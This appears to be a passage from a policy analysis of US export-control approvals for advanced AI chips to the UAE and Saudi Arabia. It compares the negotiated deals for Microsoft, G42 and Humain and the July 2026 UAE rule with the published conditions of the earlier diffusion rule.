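Microsoft was slightly more open about its partnership with G42, in which it had invested $1.5 billion. In April 2024 the two companies signed a binding contract they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards for physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and checks on customers. Microsoft also consulted members of Congress from both parties and changed the agreement in response.

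### The approvals for G42 and Humain

G42 did not yet have direct access to the most advanced chips. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems it needed to comply with American law, and that he expected it to have direct access in the future, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*.

Sixteen days later, on November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. At 60,000 TPP per chip, that is 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100 equivalents, for each company.

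| Approval | Million TPP | National limit that quarter (million TPP) | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2025 | 302 to 503 | 1,266 | 24 to 40 percent |
| G42, November 2025 | 2,100 | 1,582.5 | 133 percent |
| Humain, November 2025 | 2,100 | 1,582.5 | 133 percent |

G42 and Humain could each buy 35,000 GB300s, a third more than the approximately 26,400 a National holder could have installed by the end of 2025, and more than two and a half times their countries' allocations for ordinary licenses. But the National limit applied to installed chips, and a holder could have installed the rest from April 2026. Commerce did not publish a delivery schedule. If the deliveries took five months or more, the National quota might hardly have slowed either company.

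Commerce's wording leaves some doubt about the quantity because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that combines two AI processors with a general-purpose one. If Commerce meant 35,000 modules, each company could buy processors totaling 4.2 billion TPP, which a National holder could not have installed until the fourth quarter of 2026. The lower figure is more likely because the statement refers to "chips."

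Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements." Commerce said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about these requirements, which suggests that some details were unsettled when it announced the approvals. Commerce did not say where the chips would go, who could use them, or what would happen if a company broke the terms.

Commerce also linked the approvals to US AI partnership agreements with both countries. Al Otaiba (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington, similarly said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* that the decision followed sustained engagement between the US and UAE governments. Under the diffusion rule, G42 and Humain would have needed a government-to-government arrangement to get the National authorization, and these agreements might have met that condition.

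### The UAE's list of approved companies

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which includes NATO members and other allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the UAE was the only member of the group that belonged to none of the international export control regimes. Saudi Arabia stayed outside the group, so data centers there still needed licenses.

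BIS was not enforcing the license requirement for AI chips in Group A:5 countries, so the move alone would have let any buyer outside the embargoed group receive chips in the UAE without a license. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS kept the requirement in the UAE and exempted only the recipients it had approved. These were Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies and their subsidiaries. The eight companies were Apple, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the four large cloud companies.

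BIS set no limit on how many chips they could receive. A National holder could have had about 58,000 GB300s in the UAE that quarter. The two governments had reached a preliminary agreement in 2025 on hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to Freifeld. If the agreement covered 200,000 GB300s, their combined TPP would be 12 billion, and three National holders could have installed them in 2027. The diffusion rule might therefore have allowed a project of that size too, if several companies shared it.

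Smaller Emirati companies did less well. Under the diffusion rule, each could have received about 1,700 H100 equivalents a year without a license. The July rule has no such allowance for companies that are not on the list.

G42 and Core42 have only temporary status, which expires on April 6, 2027, about nine months after the rule took effect. BIS explains in the preamble that they must reapply if they have not become US companies by then. But under the regulation itself, their status expires on that date unless BIS gives notice, with no exception for a company that has become American. BIS also did not define "US company", so G42 could not tell whether it would have to move its headquarters, register in the United States or find American owners.

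With an American headquarters, G42 would have been eligible for the Universal authorization but would have gained little from it, because the company would have had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in the UAE. The National authorization would have suited it better, wherever it had its headquarters.

G42 and Core42 also received a narrower approval than the others. It covers only advanced computing items, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The American companies can also import other controlled equipment that a data center may need, such as thermal cameras for security.

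A company that wants to join the list has to ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Under the VEU process, the Departments of Defense and Energy could each have blocked an applicant. Government officials had disagreed over licenses for companies such as G42, partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system left no room for such debate.

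### Comparing the conditions

The table sets the published conditions of the Gulf approvals beside those of the authorizations.

| Condition | Universal and National authorizations | Microsoft, September 2025 | G42 and Humain, November 2025 | UAE list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No control or influence from the embargoed group | Unpublished | Unpublished | No general standard; G42 and Core42 must become US companies or reapply |
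| Security | FedRAMP High controls and other published standards | "Stringent," details unpublished | "Rigorous," details unpublished | None in the rule |
| Reporting | Chip counts twice a year | Unpublished | Required, details unpublished | No regular reports by recipients in the rule |
| Location | Percentages or a quota for each country | Sites unpublished | Sites unpublished | Any site in the UAE |
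| Public visibility | Holders' names and addresses | Quantity | Quantity | Names |

The security terms of the 2025 approvals cannot be compared with the diffusion rule's, because "rigorous" could mean stricter or looser than FedRAMP High. Microsoft's agreement with G42 covers many of the same subjects as the rule's guidelines, but Microsoft named only the subjects, so its account does not show which was stricter. The account does suggest that Microsoft checked customers at least as closely as the Universal authorization required, since Universal holders did not have to give BIS their customers' names.

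The July 2026 rule contains no security standards, but the listed companies may still have to meet some. BIS may have put conditions in letters to the companies, or the governments may have agreed on them in their May 2025 framework. BIS stated that approval does not override its controls on dangerous uses and users. It also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who can work with local authorities on diversion. The diffusion rule went further by requiring authorization holders to open their buildings and records to American officials.

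Under the diffusion rule, officials would have checked a company's ownership for influence from China and other embargoed countries, so an Emirati owner would not have disqualified G42. According to the Federal Register text, they would also have considered any security agreements between the governments concerned. That would probably have helped a company from the UAE, which has been a US Major Defense Partner since September 2024. The July rule instead encouraged G42 and Core42 to become American. Doing so could bring them more firmly under American law, but it would not by itself remove a Chinese investor or secure a data center in Abu Dhabi.

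The rules on location differed most. The Universal authorization's percentages would have tied Microsoft's growth in the UAE to its growth elsewhere. The published terms of the Gulf approvals contain no such link for the operator. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) notes that the UAE had reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The commitment served a similar purpose, because it would support construction in the United States as data centers grew abroad. But it required a government to invest money, whereas the percentages limited where each company could put its chips. If the UAE paid for a data center in Texas that opened two years late, it might still have kept its commitment while most of the new computing power was in Abu Dhabi.

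The Gulf approvals were initially more open about chip quantities than the authorizations would have been. Microsoft and Commerce both disclosed quantities in 2025. Under the authorizations, BIS would have published the names of VEU holders but had no plan to publish how many chips each one owned. But in July 2026, BIS published a list of names without quantities and left the address column blank for G42 and Core42.

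### Negotiated or published terms

The best argument for negotiating each approval is that BIS could increase a company's access as it gained experience with that company. Microsoft received a first set of chips under the Biden administration and a larger set in 2025. G42 worked on its compliance systems with Microsoft before it could buy the most advanced chips itself. A company with separate licenses gets no more chips until BIS approves them. Under the National authorization, the quota would have risen every quarter on a fixed schedule, regardless of how the holder did on its last inspection. To stop the increase, BIS would have had to deny the holder further chips or suspend or revoke its status.

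Negotiation also let the United States ask for things that no company could offer, such as the UAE's investments. And BIS could change its safeguards from one license to the next, as it did for Microsoft, without amending a regulation.

The number of cases was small enough to make this practical, at least in the UAE. BIS estimated that the July rule would reduce license applications by about 50 a year, across all types of goods. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that separate deals would lead to thousands of licensing decisions worldwide. A method that works for a few very large buyers in the Gulf could still fail if BIS had to apply it to 150 countries.

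The argument is weaker if the government does not disclose what it learned. Eight months after G42's first direct approval, BIS replaced a fixed quantity with unlimited access and published no inspection results to explain the change. It cited the UAE's export control system, but also the country's investments in the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Support for a military operation may justify favoring an ally, but it does not show that a data center can keep out thieves or Chinese customers.

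Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the commentary on the change as inaccurate (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He may be right that the change improves security, but outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the conditions the companies must meet and some record of how well they have met them.

Secrecy also makes suspicions of favoritism hard to answer. BIS wrote in the July rule that it intended to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, and gave no reason specific to the company. MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family, for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Warren objected that a member of the Emirati royal family behind both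 MGX and G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial. She called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

These financial ties do not show that anyone exchanged money for chips. But if BIS had published a standard, Congress could have checked whether MGX met it. In the diffusion rule, BIS also left some choices unexplained, especially its list of allies, but it did not promise favorable treatment to any company by name.

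Published terms would also have helped other buyers. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the November approvals as a regulatory precedent. An operator in Kuwait could learn from them that 35,000 GB300s was an acceptable request, but not what guards, assessors or reports to budget for. It would have to ask BIS, as applicants did under the 2024 program. Humain was in a similar position after July 2026. It had received as many chips as G42 but had no published standard to meet for license-free access.

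Some details, such as a building's layout or network design, should stay secret because an attacker could use them. BIS could withhold these and still publish the standard the building has to meet, as it did in the diffusion rule.

BIS has since published one condition that addresses the main worry about G42. It put the November 2026 control on renting computing power to Chinese companies in part 744 of the regulations, as Morrison Foerster notes, and being on the UAE list does not override that part. The control's limit is 12 million TPP, or about 200 GB300s. G42 can therefore receive any number of chips without a license, unless the supplier knows that one of G42's data centers will use more than that amount to serve Chinese companies.
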